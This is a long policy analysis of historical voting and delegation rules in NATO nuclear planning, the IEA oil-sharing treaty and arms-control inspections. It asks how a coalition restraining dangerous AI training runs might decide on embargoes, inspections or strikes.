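| Who must approve | Weapons available in a real emergency | Wrongful use in a false one |
|---|---|---|
| The president alone | 90% | 1% |
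| Two leaders together | 81% | 0.01% |
| All 15 NATO members of the 1960s | 21% | practically 0% |
| Any one of seven commanders | over 99.99% | 6.8% |
| The president or, if out of reach, any one of seven commanders | over 99.99% | 1.6% |

The last row resembles Eisenhower's arrangement. In a false emergency the president is in contact nine times out of ten and errs 1 per cent of the time. In the remaining tenth the seven commanders are on their own, and the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8 per cent:

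(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 6.8%) = 1.6%

On these figures, the condition removes most of the danger of delegation and keeps nearly all of its benefit. The real danger was probably greater, because losing contact with Washington during a crisis would itself suggest that an attack had begun. Commanders would therefore be most likely to misjudge the situation just when they gained the authority. The seven commanders would also see much the same radar reports.

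The dilemma only partly applies to an AI coalition. A nuclear attack can destroy the people who are supposed to order the response, which is the main argument for letting someone else order it. A training run leaves allied leaders able to give orders, so a coalition that pre-delegates an attack on a data centre would be doing so to save time, and has to show that it lacks the time to decide when the need arises.

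### The Athens guidelines

In 1954 NATO came close to adopting an automatic trigger. Senior officers drafting its new strategy approved a text under which a general alert would carry full authority to use atomic weapons. The final version left this out, according to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of how the alliance planned to decide on nuclear use. For years afterward, there was confusion about who could order nuclear use. Some people thought American commanders already had the authority. West Germany's top general, Adolf Heusinger, thought the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who leads NATO's forces, could do nothing without unanimous approval from the North Atlantic Council, where all members are represented.

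Ministers meeting in Athens in May 1962 approved guidelines that made consultation depend on the time available. If the Soviet Union launched a nuclear attack, the chance to consult would be "extremely limited". After a large conventional attack, members "anticipated" that they would consult. They agreed that a nuclear decision would be "subject to prior consultation" in the Council only for a smaller or more ambiguous attack that conventional forces could not hold. The United States and Britain also promised to consult before using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, if time permitted.

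NATO told the public less, promising in its communiqué an exchange of information about the role of nuclear weapons (reprinted in *50th Anniversary of the First Meeting of the NPG*). Ten days after the meeting, a British member of parliament asked the defence minister, Harold Watkinson, whether consultation as far as possible was the same as a joint decision. Watkinson answered that Britain's special agreement with the United States did provide for joint decision (Hansard, 1962). On the general issue, he had already said that the president had the ultimate decision over all American weapons.

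The guidelines gave the other allies no formal veto. A 1985 US Senate report concluded from their phrase "time and circumstances permitting" that consultation was not mandatory and that commanders could release the weapons without it. In 1968 most allies accepted that the nuclear power would decide and that consultation did not aim at unanimity. They would be told of a request to use the weapons and would give their views. NATO also agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries on or from whose territory the weapons would be used, and of those that supplied the warheads or the means of delivery.

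Canadian and British representatives suggested letting the Council block nuclear use even after the president had released the weapons. American officials refused, partly because an enemy could then paralyse NATO by destroying a single communication channel. They also resisted setting any detailed procedure. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird argued in 1969 that complicated rules might tempt the Soviet Union to test the alliance's resolve.

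Some governments held more physical vetoes. Italy had obtained a dual-key arrangement for the American Jupiter missiles on its soil, under which both countries had to take part in a launch. In the 1980s, crews preferred to move American cruise missiles out of their bases before firing them, which required the host country's help. This kind of veto doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how much time is left, but it can still fail. The National Security Archive notes that the Supreme Commander had effective power to use the weapons in an emergency, regardless of the agreements with host governments.

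Some allies did not want a larger say in nuclear decisions. Danish officials feared in the 1950s that if voters knew Denmark could influence a nuclear decision, they would press the government to prevent one. The West German government saw advantages in leaving the final decision to Washington, provided it could speak to the president first, because a slow decision could mean fighting and nuclear explosions deep inside Germany.

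The consultation might well have failed in a war. In a 1975 exercise, requests took so long to reach the Council and the capitals that American officials were concerned. Commanders were supposed to send a warning message before each request so that governments could start considering it. A participant in a 1968 exercise noticed staff officers trying to make the military situation look desperate enough for leaders to say yes. A coalition that relies on its cyber command or intelligence services to report on a rival's AI progress should expect them to slant their reports in a similar way.

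Consulting could also alert the enemy. In 1983 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, sent its officers abroad a fairly accurate description of NATO's consultation procedure and told them to look for signs of it as a warning of attack. A state conducting a forbidden training run would watch the allies' meetings for the same reason, and might speed up the run or move its model if it saw the meetings start.

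For an AI agreement, the main weakness of the Athens formula is that it requires consultation only if time permits. Whoever holds the weapons decides whether time permits, and can usually find a reason why it doesn't. The members could set a figure instead, for example by requiring consultation whenever their technical panel estimates that more than three days remain. The panel's estimate would then determine whether consultation was required, and the Americans' objection that a rival could exploit a known procedure would still apply.

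### Voting formulas for the Multilateral Force

Several European governments wanted control over nuclear weapons because they doubted that an American president would still use them to defend Europe once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. From 1960 the United States promoted the Multilateral Force, a fleet of surface ships armed with Polaris nuclear missiles and crewed by sailors from several NATO countries. The members then had to decide who could order the missiles to be fired.

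The Americans had already rejected unanimity for their own weapons, because any of the fifteen members could then have blocked their use. The alternative closest to American policy was a veto for the United States. Time reported that Under Secretary of State George Ball proposed keeping the veto at first and eventually handing control to some kind of executive body. The French called the plan the "multilateral farce", because sharing would be an illusion while Washington kept control. West Germany was expected to pay 40 per cent of the cost. According to The Harvard Crimson, its defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, talked openly of persuading the Americans to give up any special veto once the force existed.

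An American official defended the veto on different grounds in a memo held by the National Security Archive. He saw it as a way to ensure that the United States stayed involved in Europe. He expected that without it there would be a stream of motions tending to push the Americans out. He was willing to reconsider even the unanimity rule as the members gained experience.

Several people proposed majority voting. Klaus Knorr, a nuclear strategist, suggested in 1963 that all fifteen members decide by consensus in peacetime and that a group of five decide by majority in war. Under his plan, three countries without nuclear weapons could vote to use them over the objections of the United States and Britain. General Lauris Norstad, who had just retired as Supreme Commander, proposed a group of the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and perhaps two rotating members. A member that lost the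 vote could withhold its nuclear forces, except for those it had already committed to NATO. Secretary General Dirk Stikker proposed weighted voting and a "restricted group" of states, but the United States accepted neither.

Delegating the decision to the Supreme Commander would have been quicker than any vote. But allied governments already worried, from handling existing weapons, that their own units might fire on an international commander's orders without national approval. In 1959 Britain insisted on procedures to rule out unauthorised use by the Supreme Commander. The post also always goes to an American general, so governments that distrusted an American veto had little reason to prefer an American commander.

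No formula could satisfy both sides, because the Europeans wanted a force that would fire even if the United States hesitated, which an American veto would rule out, and the United States would not let other countries vote it into a nuclear war. According to Kustnetsov's *The Multilateral Force debates*, the United States also came to value the project as a way of keeping West Germany out of a close military union with France. The Americans had to reassure the Soviet Union that the force was not meant to give Germany control of nuclear weapons. In 1964 Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked the Dutch foreign minister to explain this to Prime Minister Nikita Khrushchev, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Meeting Minutes, Council of Ministers of the Netherlands, 'Multilateral Nuclear Force'* (1964).

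By the mid-1960s NATO had given up on shared weapons. In May 1965 US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed a committee of defence ministers, which led NATO to create the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966. Seven ministers attended its first meeting the following April. The group discussed policy and plans in peacetime but had no substantive role in a wartime decision. It gave the allies influence over US plans, but the president still decided whether to carry them out.

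### Missile defence and the 2025 drone incursions

Interceptors leave even less time for a vote. If one ignores the air, the curve of the Earth and the time the engine burns, a ballistic missile on its most economical path covers a distance R in √(2R ÷ g) seconds, where g is the acceleration of gravity. For a range of 2,000 kilometres:

√(2 × 2,000,000 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 640 seconds, or about 11 minutes

The defenders must detect the missile, work out where it is going and launch an interceptor within that time. Even an agreement as quick as the one the allies reached after the attacks of September 2001 would come far too late.

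NATO deals with this by separating approval of the policy from the decision to fire. In NATO air missions, the Council sets the rules of engagement unanimously and the Supreme Commander carries them out (RFE/RL, 2025). Each member can therefore block the rules in advance, but it gets no vote when an object appears on the radar. Events in March 2026 followed the usual pattern. NATO shot down an Iranian ballistic missile aimed at Türkiye, and the head of its Air Command immediately raised the alliance's missile-defence posture. The Supreme Commander agreed with his recommendation to keep it at the higher level. The Council discussed the matter the next day, according to SHAPE's *NATO Increases Alliance-Wide Ballistic Missile Defence Posture* (2026).

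Allies have found it harder to agree on rules for aircraft and drones, because these are slower than missiles and their purpose is less obvious. Outside NATO missions, each country polices its own airspace. Some let their forces fire based on radar alone, while others require a pilot to see the target first. Euronews (2025) reported that these differences made it very difficult for the Supreme Commander to act quickly. But when nearly 20 drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, NATO officials said national restrictions had caused no problem, so the evidence that slow rules hindered the response that night is weak.

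Allied defence chiefs were nonetheless working to change the rules in October 2025. They were drafting common guidelines that would take account of an aircraft's weapons and flight path, according to a Telegraph report cited in Kohanets's *NATO Could Soon Let Allies Shoot Down Russian Jets Without Warning*. Secretary General Mark Rutte said he left engagement decisions to the military and that NATO would not shoot down an aircraft for an occasional entry into allied airspace.

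During 2026 NATO upgraded air policing to air defence, under the responsibility of the Supreme Commander. At a summit in Ankara the allies agreed to convert the patrols over Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. According to Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*, the authority to fire now runs from the Supreme Commander through an air operations centre in Germany down to the pilot. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said that restrictions no longer prevented the pilot "from pressing the button". The detail about pilots comes only from this defence news site and Pevkur's remark. If it is right, NATO has passed authority much further down the chain of command than Eisenhower was willing to.

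### Interception over one's own territory and attack on someone else's

NATO could do this because a pilot over Estonia is defending the territory of a government that has agreed to the rules. Eisenhower drew a similar distinction. He considered advance authority to hit bombers and submarines far from civilians "a very much less serious matter" than other nuclear use, and he gave commanders the most freedom in those cases. They had less freedom when American forces overseas were attacked, and they could strike the Soviet Union on their own authority only if the United States was under attack.

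Interception is easier to pre-delegate partly because the evidence is better. An incoming missile shows up on radar and has few innocent explanations, while the purpose of a data centre is much harder to judge from outside. Mistaken interceptions also tend to have less serious consequences. Shooting down a harmless drone wastes a missile. Shooting down a stray aircraft can kill its crew and cause a serious crisis, which is presumably why Rutte was cautious, but the aircraft was at least in allied airspace. Bombing a harmless data centre kills people in their own country, and their government may well treat it as the start of a war.

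The time limits also differ, because a missile arrives in minutes whereas the largest training runs take months. A missile engagement ends once the interceptor hits, but a strike on a data centre may need repeating if the rival has saved a copy of its model elsewhere. A commander with authority for one attack could therefore commit the allies to a campaign.

For a coalition against dangerous AI projects, the nearest equivalents of missile interception are actions on its own territory, such as stopping a chip shipment at the border, cutting off a rival's access to members' data centres, or blocking an intrusion into their networks. Members could reasonably let officials take these steps under rules agreed beforehand. Sabotage inside another state is much closer to Eisenhower's case of an attack on Soviet territory, even if nobody is expected to die.

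Preparation falls between the two. Under a British-American agreement of 1958, commanders who received warning of an imminent attack could send bombers as far as a set line, but the crews needed definite instructions to cross it. In the 1980s the Supreme Commander could move cruise missiles out of their bases if a nuclear attack seemed imminent, but had no authority to fire them. A coalition could let its commander ready aircraft and cyber tools on the first credible warning and leave the decision to use them to governments. In the earlier example of a 145-day run, where preparation takes 14 days, governments would then have up to 65 days to deliberate instead of 51. However, the rival may notice the preparations and mistake them for an attack.

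This would not be enough for a coalition that detects a 13-day run late. Its members would also have to delegate in advance the authority to attack, on evidence much weaker than a radar track, or accept that they cannot stop runs of that length.

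## Weighted votes and an automatic trigger in the oil-sharing agreement of 1974

NATO considered an automatic trigger for its atomic weapons in 1954 and dropped it. Twenty years later, sixteen oil-importing countries adopted one for a less dangerous but still costly obligation, which was to ration oil at home in a severe shortage and share what was left with each other. They had just failed to respond jointly to the oil crisis of 1973–74, and they founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in Paris to run the scheme. According to the IEA's official history (1994), the founders had learned from the crisis that a response that first needed a unanimous political decision might never come.

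### The 7 per cent trigger

The founding treaty, reprinted in the United Nations' *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (1977), measures an actual or expected loss of oil against average daily consumption over four recent quarters.

| Loss of oil | What members must do | Votes needed to stop it in 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| The group loses at least 7% | Each cuts consumption by 7%, and all share the available oil | 60% of weighted votes and 12 of 16 countries |
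| The group loses at least 12% | Each cuts consumption by 10%, and all share the available oil | The same |
| One member loses more than 7% | The others make up its loss beyond the first 7% | 14 of 16 countries |

Members also had to hold reserves, equal at first to 60 days of net imports and later to 90. Suppose the group normally uses 100 barrels a day and its supply falls to 90. Members cut their consumption to 93 and draw the other three barrels from their reserves, each in proportion to the reserves it must hold. A member that normally uses 10 barrels and must hold 12 per cent of the group's reserves may consume 9.3 barrels. It takes 0.36 of a barrel from its own reserves and has a right to 8.94 from production and imports. If production and imports give it only 7, the others owe it 1.94, and if they give it 9.5, it owes the others 0.56.

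The treaty contains no penalties for breaking these rules. But the formula allocates oil as if every member had cut its consumption, so a member that didn't cut gets no extra oil.

The IEA's permanent staff, the Secretariat, decides whether a loss has reached the threshold. In practice this means its executive director, as Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA marks 25th anniversary with expanded role* explains. Governments then have a series of deadlines:

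1. A committee of senior officials from every member meets within 48 hours to check the data.
2. It reports to the Governing Board, made up of ministers or their delegates, within another 48 hours.
3. The Board meets within 48 hours of receiving the report.
4. The measures stand unless the Board votes within a further 48 hours to stop, limit or reschedule them.
5. Members carry them out within 15 days.

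These add up to 23 days (4 × 2 + 15), although according to the IEA's history the worst case is 24 days and an urgent case should take much less. Only eight days are for deciding. Those eight days would fit easily into the 51 that the five allies had to deliberate about a 145-day training run, but would use up most of a 13-day run. The Secretariat also has better evidence than an AI coalition could expect, because oil companies and member governments send it their figures.

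Even so, the finding requires judgement. The Secretariat has to estimate how much supply the world has lost and what members would otherwise have received. In June 1980 the executive director, Ulf Lantzke, also set out which shortages should count. He included those caused by wars, natural disasters and export cuts made for political or economic reasons, but excluded those caused by strikes or ordinary market fluctuations and those that would soon end. According to the IEA's history, this made the trigger somewhat less automatic.

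### Votes to stop the measures

The treaty gave each of its sixteen founders three general votes, 48 in all. It divided another 100 votes according to oil consumption. The United States received 48 of these, Japan 15, Germany 8, and Ireland and Luxembourg none. In total, the United States had 51 of the 148 votes, Japan 18, Germany 11, and Britain and Italy 9 each.

Once the Secretariat had found a loss of 7 per cent for the group, opponents could stop the measures only with a special majority of 89 combined votes and 36 general votes, which meant twelve countries. The treaty banning chemical weapons uses the same kind of reverse vote for some inspections. Abstaining helped the measures go ahead, because the number of votes needed to stop them was fixed.

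The rule prevented the United States from controlling the outcome on its own. It needed eleven other countries to stop the measures. It also could not keep them going alone, because the other fifteen members had 97 votes and needed only 89 to stop them. If Britain sided with the United States, the remaining members had 88 votes and could not stop the measures. Support from Canada instead would not have been enough, because Canada had eight votes, which left the others with exactly 89.

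Any five members, however small, could also keep the measures going, since only eleven countries would then be left to vote against them. Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Switzerland would have been enough, with 18 of the 148 votes between them. For the single-country trigger, only general votes counted and any three members could prevent a stop, so the country short of oil would need the support of only two other members. The amended treaty text on the Latvian legal site Likumi.lv keeps the 60 per cent requirement for the group measures but raises the general votes needed to 68, and to 81 for the single-country trigger. If each member still has three general votes, that means 23 and 27 countries.

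All this applies only if the Secretariat finds a shortage. If it doesn't, a member can take its case to the Board, but supporters of action then need 60 per cent of the combined votes and half the general votes cast to start it. Which side has to gather a majority therefore depends on the Secretariat's finding. The Board can also adopt emergency measures that are not in the treaty, but only unanimously, so governments can be outvoted on when their obligations apply but not on taking on new ones.

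Under the treaty, measures already under way end if the Secretariat finds that the shortage has eased, unless a special majority votes to keep them. Without such a finding, a special majority can end them at any time.

### Six collective actions and no use of the trigger

The IEA has never activated the sharing system. The first serious test came after the Iranian revolution almost stopped the country's oil exports in December 1978. The following March the Board saw a risk that supply would fall short by about two million barrels a day, or 5 per cent of members' consumption. It asked members to cut demand by that amount. This was a political promise without national quotas, so it was hard to hold any one government responsible. Prices doubled during 1979 and reached about $40 a barrel in late 1980, after war broke out between Iraq and Iran. Even then, the group's loss never came close to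 the 7 per cent needed to trigger sharing.

Sweden's loss exceeded 7 per cent, and in May 1979 it asked for the single-country trigger to be activated. By 1994 this was the only formal request made. The Board found too little support for activating the system and sent the case back to the Secretariat, which attributed the shortage to a severe winter, reduced Soviet deliveries, price controls and technical problems. Several oil companies said they were willing to help, conditions improved, and the matter ended there.

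Members then wrote a second set of rules for smaller disruptions. Since 1981 the Board has had to meet promptly after a significant disruption and decide "what action, if any, is necessary" to avoid serious economic damage. A decision of 1984 gave releases from reserves a larger role. The IEA has since taken six collective actions, none of them through the 7 per cent trigger:

- **1991:** An IEA factsheet records that the agency activated a plan for 2.5 million barrels a day on 17 January, as the American-led attack on Iraqi forces began. The crisis had started the previous August. This time the plan assigned amounts to each country.
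- **2005:** Members responded to Hurricane Katrina, which the IEA's *Oil Supply Security* presents as proof that the agency could act decisively.
- **2011:** Twelve members released about 60 million barrels during the war in Libya. Clayton (2012) reports that prices had risen by more than 20 per cent in six months and that governments feared for the economic recovery.
- **2022:** Members agreed two releases after Russia invaded Ukraine. The first was 62.7 million barrels, according to Hellenic Shipping News' *IEA Member Countries agree to new emergency oil stock release* (2022), and the two together came to 182.7 million, according to Newsday (2026).
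- **2026:** After war in the Middle East nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, the largest amount so far.

The 2026 decision came eleven days after the war began, less than half the treaty's worst case. The war started on 28 February, the emergency meeting took place on 10 March and the unanimous agreement followed the next day (IEA, 2026).

Delivery took much longer, because members released the oil at a pace that suited their national circumstances. An IEA update (2026) explains that stocks in Asia and Oceania were available immediately, but those in Europe and the Americas only from the end of March. Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026) reports that about 100 million of the promised barrels had still not reached the market on 7 October. Under the treaty's procedure, members would have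 had 15 days to start their measures. An AI coalition could have the same problem if its members agreed on an embargo within a week and then spent months writing the export rules.

### Why members never used the trigger

One explanation is that the founders tied the trigger to lost supply rather than to price. Oil & Gas Journal's *Iea's Weakening System* argues that isolated shortages don't occur in a working market. A country that loses one supplier bids for oil from another, the price rises everywhere, and buyers use less. A disruption can therefore do great economic damage without leaving any country 7 per cent short. The crisis of 1979–81 fits this account well, since prices soared while the group's loss stayed below the threshold.

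Members could have lowered the threshold or tied it to the price. Either change would have required a unanimous amendment, so perhaps a single government prevented it. But the rules they agreed on in 1981 added no automatic trigger for smaller losses and instead required a meeting and left the decision to the Board. This suggests that governments wanted to keep the choice for themselves.

Other evidence supports this. At the end of 1980 ministers acknowledged that their voluntary measures were partly meant to keep any member's situation from justifying the single-country trigger. During the Gulf crisis ten years later, Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA SNUBS BUSH ON STRATEGIC OIL* (1990) predicted that Japan and Germany would probably refuse to share their oil. The Board has also made little use of its elaborate voting system. In practice it decides by consensus, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA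 organization reflects autonomy, member consensus* (1999).

Sweden's case is weaker evidence than it first appears. Its loss was above the threshold, but it resulted from price controls and bad weather, which the founders did not have in mind.

The crisis of 2026 is a better test, because the loss was large and the cause was a war. The IEA estimated that world supply fell by eight million barrels a day in March, according to Infostart's *Nemzetközi Energiaügynökség* (2026). The Strait of Hormuz had carried about 20 million barrels a day, or roughly a fifth of the world's oil, so the loss was around 8 per cent of world supply. The Secretariat assumes that members lose oil in the same proportion as the world when it lacks detailed figures. The group may well have passed 7 per cent on that rough calculation. The executive director, Fatih Birol, said in mid-March that the loss already exceeded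 that of the 1973 crisis, as Liberal.gr's *Πετρέλαιο* reported. Yet the IEA's announcement of the release does not mention a finding under the treaty.

Both explanations are probably right, for different crises. The threshold was too high for the price shock of 1979, or measured the wrong thing. In 2026 it may have been low enough, but governments still chose to release oil, which they could agree on quickly and which did not force anyone to ration it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Crude Calculations* found in August that six months of war had barely reduced global growth, and the released oil was part of the reason.

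The treaty still helped, because it required members to build up the reserves they later released. The trigger may also have encouraged governments to act voluntarily, since the alternative was worse, but there is little evidence for this apart from the ministers' statement in 1980.

A coalition that set its trigger at a fixed amount of computing power could repeat the founders' mistake, because better training methods would let a rival stay below the threshold. Its members might also avoid asking for a finding they would have to act on. And the coalition could not count on agreeing as quickly as the oil-sharing countries did in March 2026, because their release of oil stocks was meant to hold down prices for every member, whereas an attack on a data centre would expose some members to retaliation.

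### Votes and voting power among five allies

Weighted voting can give a member much more or much less power than its share of the votes. Suppose five allies, A to E, receive 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 votes, in proportion to the computing power they own. A proposal to act needs 60 votes.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures power by counting how often each member can change the result. One lists every combination of members that could win a vote and identifies the members in each who could defeat the proposal by switching sides. A has to be in every winning combination, because the other four have only 50 votes together. A also needs at least ten more votes, which any one of B, C or D can supply but E can't.

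| Members voting for action | Number of combinations | Total votes | Who could defeat it by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and one of B, C, D | 3 | 60 to 70 | A and that partner |
| A, E and one of B, C, D | 3 | 65 to 75 | A and the partner other than E |
| A and two of B, C, D | 3 | 75 to 85 | A |
| A, E and two of B, C, D | 3 | 80 to 90 | A |
| A, B, C and D | 1 | 95 | A |
| All five | 1 | 100 | A |

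A is decisive in all 14 winning combinations. B, C and D are decisive in two each, and E in none. That makes 20 decisive positions altogether:

A: 14 ÷ 20 = 70%

B, C and D: 2 ÷ 20 = 10% each

E: 0 ÷ 20 = 0%

B has twice as many votes as D but no more power. E may attend every meeting and share the costs, but its vote never affects the result. If the quota rises to 65, A and D can no longer win by themselves, but they can win with E. The shares of power become 62, 14, 14, 5 and 5 per cent, so the smallest member gains power from a rule that makes action harder.

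Requiring a minimum number of countries, as the IEA does, helps small members more. If action needs 60 votes and at least three of the five allies, A keeps its veto but needs any two of the others to join it. Eleven combinations can then win. A is decisive in all of them and each of the others in three, so A has 48 per cent of the power and B, C, D and E have 13 per cent each.

These figures are calculated as if every combination of votes were equally likely. Real allies vote in blocs, and a member with no formal power may still persuade others. The index is most useful for spotting vetoes, and votes that can never change the outcome, before anyone signs an agreement.

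A reverse vote with the same weights would let A use its veto to keep an operation going, because the other four could not stop it alone if stopping took 60 votes. The IEA's founders avoided giving the United States that power, though by only eight votes.

### What an AI coalition could count

Oil consumption was a sensible basis for the IEA's votes because the largest consumers also had to make the largest cuts, but it meant that a country could gain votes by using more oil. Weighting votes by computing power would create the same problem in a coalition meant to restrain AI projects, since members could gain influence by building data centres. It would also heavily favour the United States, and China if it joined. However, an agreement would restrain little if the owners of the most chips rejected it.

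Votes weighted by leverage over the chip supply would favour a different group of countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts and materials. This weighting would suit decisions about embargoes, because these countries would have to enforce them and would lose the sales. It would be less relevant to a decision to bomb a data centre.

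If votes followed military contribution, the United States would again come first, with Britain and France well behind. The governments voting for a strike would then be the ones sending their own pilots. But they could refuse to send pilots under any voting rule, so the extra votes would mostly help them overrule allies without forces to contribute that could still suffer retaliation.

Weighting votes by exposure to retaliation would favour those allies, which in a conflict with China would be Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. NATO did something similar in 1968 when it promised special weight to the views of countries on or from whose territory nuclear weapons would be used. Exposure is harder to measure than chips or aircraft, because every government can argue that it would be the first target, including of cyberattacks, which can be launched from any distance. Exposed members might also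 block justified strikes. A coalition could limit that problem by weighting votes by exposure only for military action, and by leverage over chip supply for embargoes. One AI proposal uses thresholds of GDP and population instead of any of the four measures.

Whatever measure the coalition uses to assign votes, members' shares of it will change. The IEA reviews its voting weights every year but can alter them only unanimously, so a member that would lose votes can block the change. This is tolerable because oil consumption shifts slowly. A country's share of the world's AI chips can change a great deal in two years, so votes fixed when the treaty was signed could soon give too much weight to members whose share has fallen. Recalculating the votes automatically would solve this, but would give members more reason to buy chips just to gain votes.

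## Votes to start or to stop an inspection under chemical and nuclear-test treaties

The oil-sharing countries used a reverse vote to decide when to ration fuel. Two arms-control treaties of the 1990s dealt with a problem closer to an AI coalition's, which is how to get inspectors into a suspected site before its owner can remove the evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, whereas the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires a majority vote to start one.

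### Twelve hours to stop a chemical inspection

Any member of the chemical treaty can demand a challenge inspection, at short notice, of any place in another member's territory. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* sets out the rules. The member sends its request to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, and to the OPCW's Executive Council of 41 governments. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires 31 votes, three-quarters of all its members. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

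The accuser and the accused cannot vote. If both sit on the Council, opponents need 31 of the other 39 votes to stop the inspection, so nine governments can block them by abstaining or staying away. Preparations go ahead while the Council decides.

The treaty's annex, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, gives the rest of the timetable, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006) gives the end point.

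| Hours after inspectors reach the point of entry | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| −12 | The Director-General has told the state which site they will inspect |
| 12 | The state has begun recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 | The inspectors have reached the edge of the site |
| 108 | They have got inside |
| 192 | They have finished |

With the minimum 12 hours' notice, inspectors are inside within five days and finished within eight and a half (12 + 192 = 204 hours). The OPCW also needs time to assemble and fly in a team, and the treaty sets no figure for this.

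Most of the possible delay comes from arguments about the perimeter. A state that dislikes the boundary in the request can propose a wider one and negotiate for up to 72 hours after the inspectors arrive at the wider boundary. During the negotiations, the inspectors can watch the exits and take air and soil samples outside the fence. Once they are inside, the state may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, under a rule called "managed access". It must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is harmless.

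An AI coalition could easily fit such an inspection into a 145-day training run, and the inspection would probably establish the facts faster than the 20 days assumed earlier for attribution. Even in a 13-day run, it would leave four or five days if the coalition noticed the run at once. But the coalition would have to change some of the details. Logging off the computers would defeat the purpose of inspecting a data centre. The treaty also exempts people and their private cars from searches as they leave, which matters little for tonnes of chemicals but would let an employee drive away with a model's weights on a portable disk.

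### Ninety-six hours to start a nuclear-test inspection

The test-ban treaty has a network of stations that monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. If the stations or a member's own instruments detect something suspicious, any member can request an on-site inspection. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) reprints the procedure along with a history of the negotiations.

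The Director-General informs the accused state within six hours and asks for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and 30 of its 51 members must vote for the inspection. As under the chemical treaty, the two states in the dispute cannot vote. If the Council approves, the inspectors must reach the point of entry within six days of the request. According to the Acronym Institute, they should be at the site within a week.

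On paper, the vote adds little time. The Council deliberates while the accused state prepares its answer and the staff prepare the team, and a week is not much longer than the chemical treaty's worst case. The rules differ much more in how many governments must support an inspection. Suppose that 20 of the 51 members favour one, 15 oppose it and 16 are undecided and abstain. Under the test-ban treaty, the inspection would fall ten votes short. Under the chemical treaty's rule, it would go ahead, because opponents on a council of that size would need 39 votes to stop it.

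Later decisions about the same inspection follow different rules.

| Decision | Votes needed | If too few members vote |
|---|---|---|
| Start the inspection | 30 to approve | No inspection |
| Continue after a progress report, due within 25 days | 26 to stop | It continues |
| Drill for evidence | 26 to approve | No drilling |
| Extend the inspection from 60 days to as many as 130 | 26 to approve | It ends after 60 days |
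| End early, on the inspectors' recommendation | 34 to reject the recommendation | It ends |

The Council has 72 hours for each decision after the first vote. The negotiators made it hard to start an inspection, but once one is under way, its opponents need a majority of the whole Council to stop it. An AI coalition could also change the default at each stage, though for sabotage or strikes it would probably want the opposite default once a campaign has started, so that the campaign ends unless members vote to continue.

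### The bargain of August 1996

Negotiators called a vote to stop an inspection a "red light" and a vote to start one a "green light". The United States wanted a red light, and most Western delegations supported a quick procedure. They feared that a debate in the Council would give a cheating state time to destroy the evidence. China, India, Pakistan, Russia, Israel and some non-aligned countries worried more about harassment and about spies at their military sites. They wanted a green light that required a two-thirds or three-quarters majority.

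The dispute was partly about what evidence could support a request for an inspection. The United States insisted on allowing evidence from "national technical means", which include spy satellites and intercepted communications. Otherwise, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies might have refused to tell the Senate that the treaty was verifiable. China objected that only a few states had such means and could use them selectively. It eventually accepted the American position on evidence and then concentrated on making the voting rule stricter.

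Australia, following an earlier French idea, had proposed tying the voting rule to the source of the evidence. If a request relied on the treaty's own monitoring network, the inspection would go ahead unless two-thirds of the Council voted against it. If it relied only on national intelligence, two-thirds would have to vote in favour. Iran would have accepted requests based on the network alone and required a three-quarters vote to stop the first phase. Both drafts required a two-thirds vote for the more intrusive second phase.

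Jaap Ramaker, who chaired the test-ban talks, proposed in his draft of May 1996 that a simple majority of the Council, 26 votes, be enough to approve an inspection. The United States indicated that it could accept this. China objected that an inspection was a matter of substance, which the Council decided by a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes. Britain, France and Russia were willing to accept three-fifths, or 31 votes. The United States refused to go above a simple majority until early August, when China made clear it would not sign without a concession. The two countries settled on 30 votes. Ramaker presented the change as procedural, although he had been telling other governments since June that the text was closed.

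China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel resisted a red light in 1996, but all five had signed the chemical treaty in 1993, so they did not object to reverse votes in principle. They may have treated the two treaties differently partly because a nuclear-test inspection exposes more. The chemical treaty allows about three and a half days inside a site, under managed access. A nuclear-test inspection can last more than four months and include overflights and drilling, possibly near a nuclear-weapons site. Governments may be more willing to give up control over an inspection when its limits are narrow. This is an inference from the two treaty texts, and the chemical negotiators may have had other reasons.

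Australia's proposal is worth reconsidering for AI. A coalition could use a reverse vote, in which action goes ahead unless members vote to stop it, when a jointly run power meter indicates a forbidden training run, and an ordinary vote when the evidence comes from one member's spies. Small allies would have some protection against being rushed into action by intelligence they cannot check. However, a rival that refused to install meters would benefit from the slower ordinary vote, so the coalition would have to treat a refusal as grounds for the reverse vote too.

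### No challenge inspection since 1997

The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, so its Executive Council does not exist and nobody has used the 30-vote rule. The chemical treaty has been in force since 1997, but the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) stated that no member had ever requested a challenge inspection, and no request has become public since.

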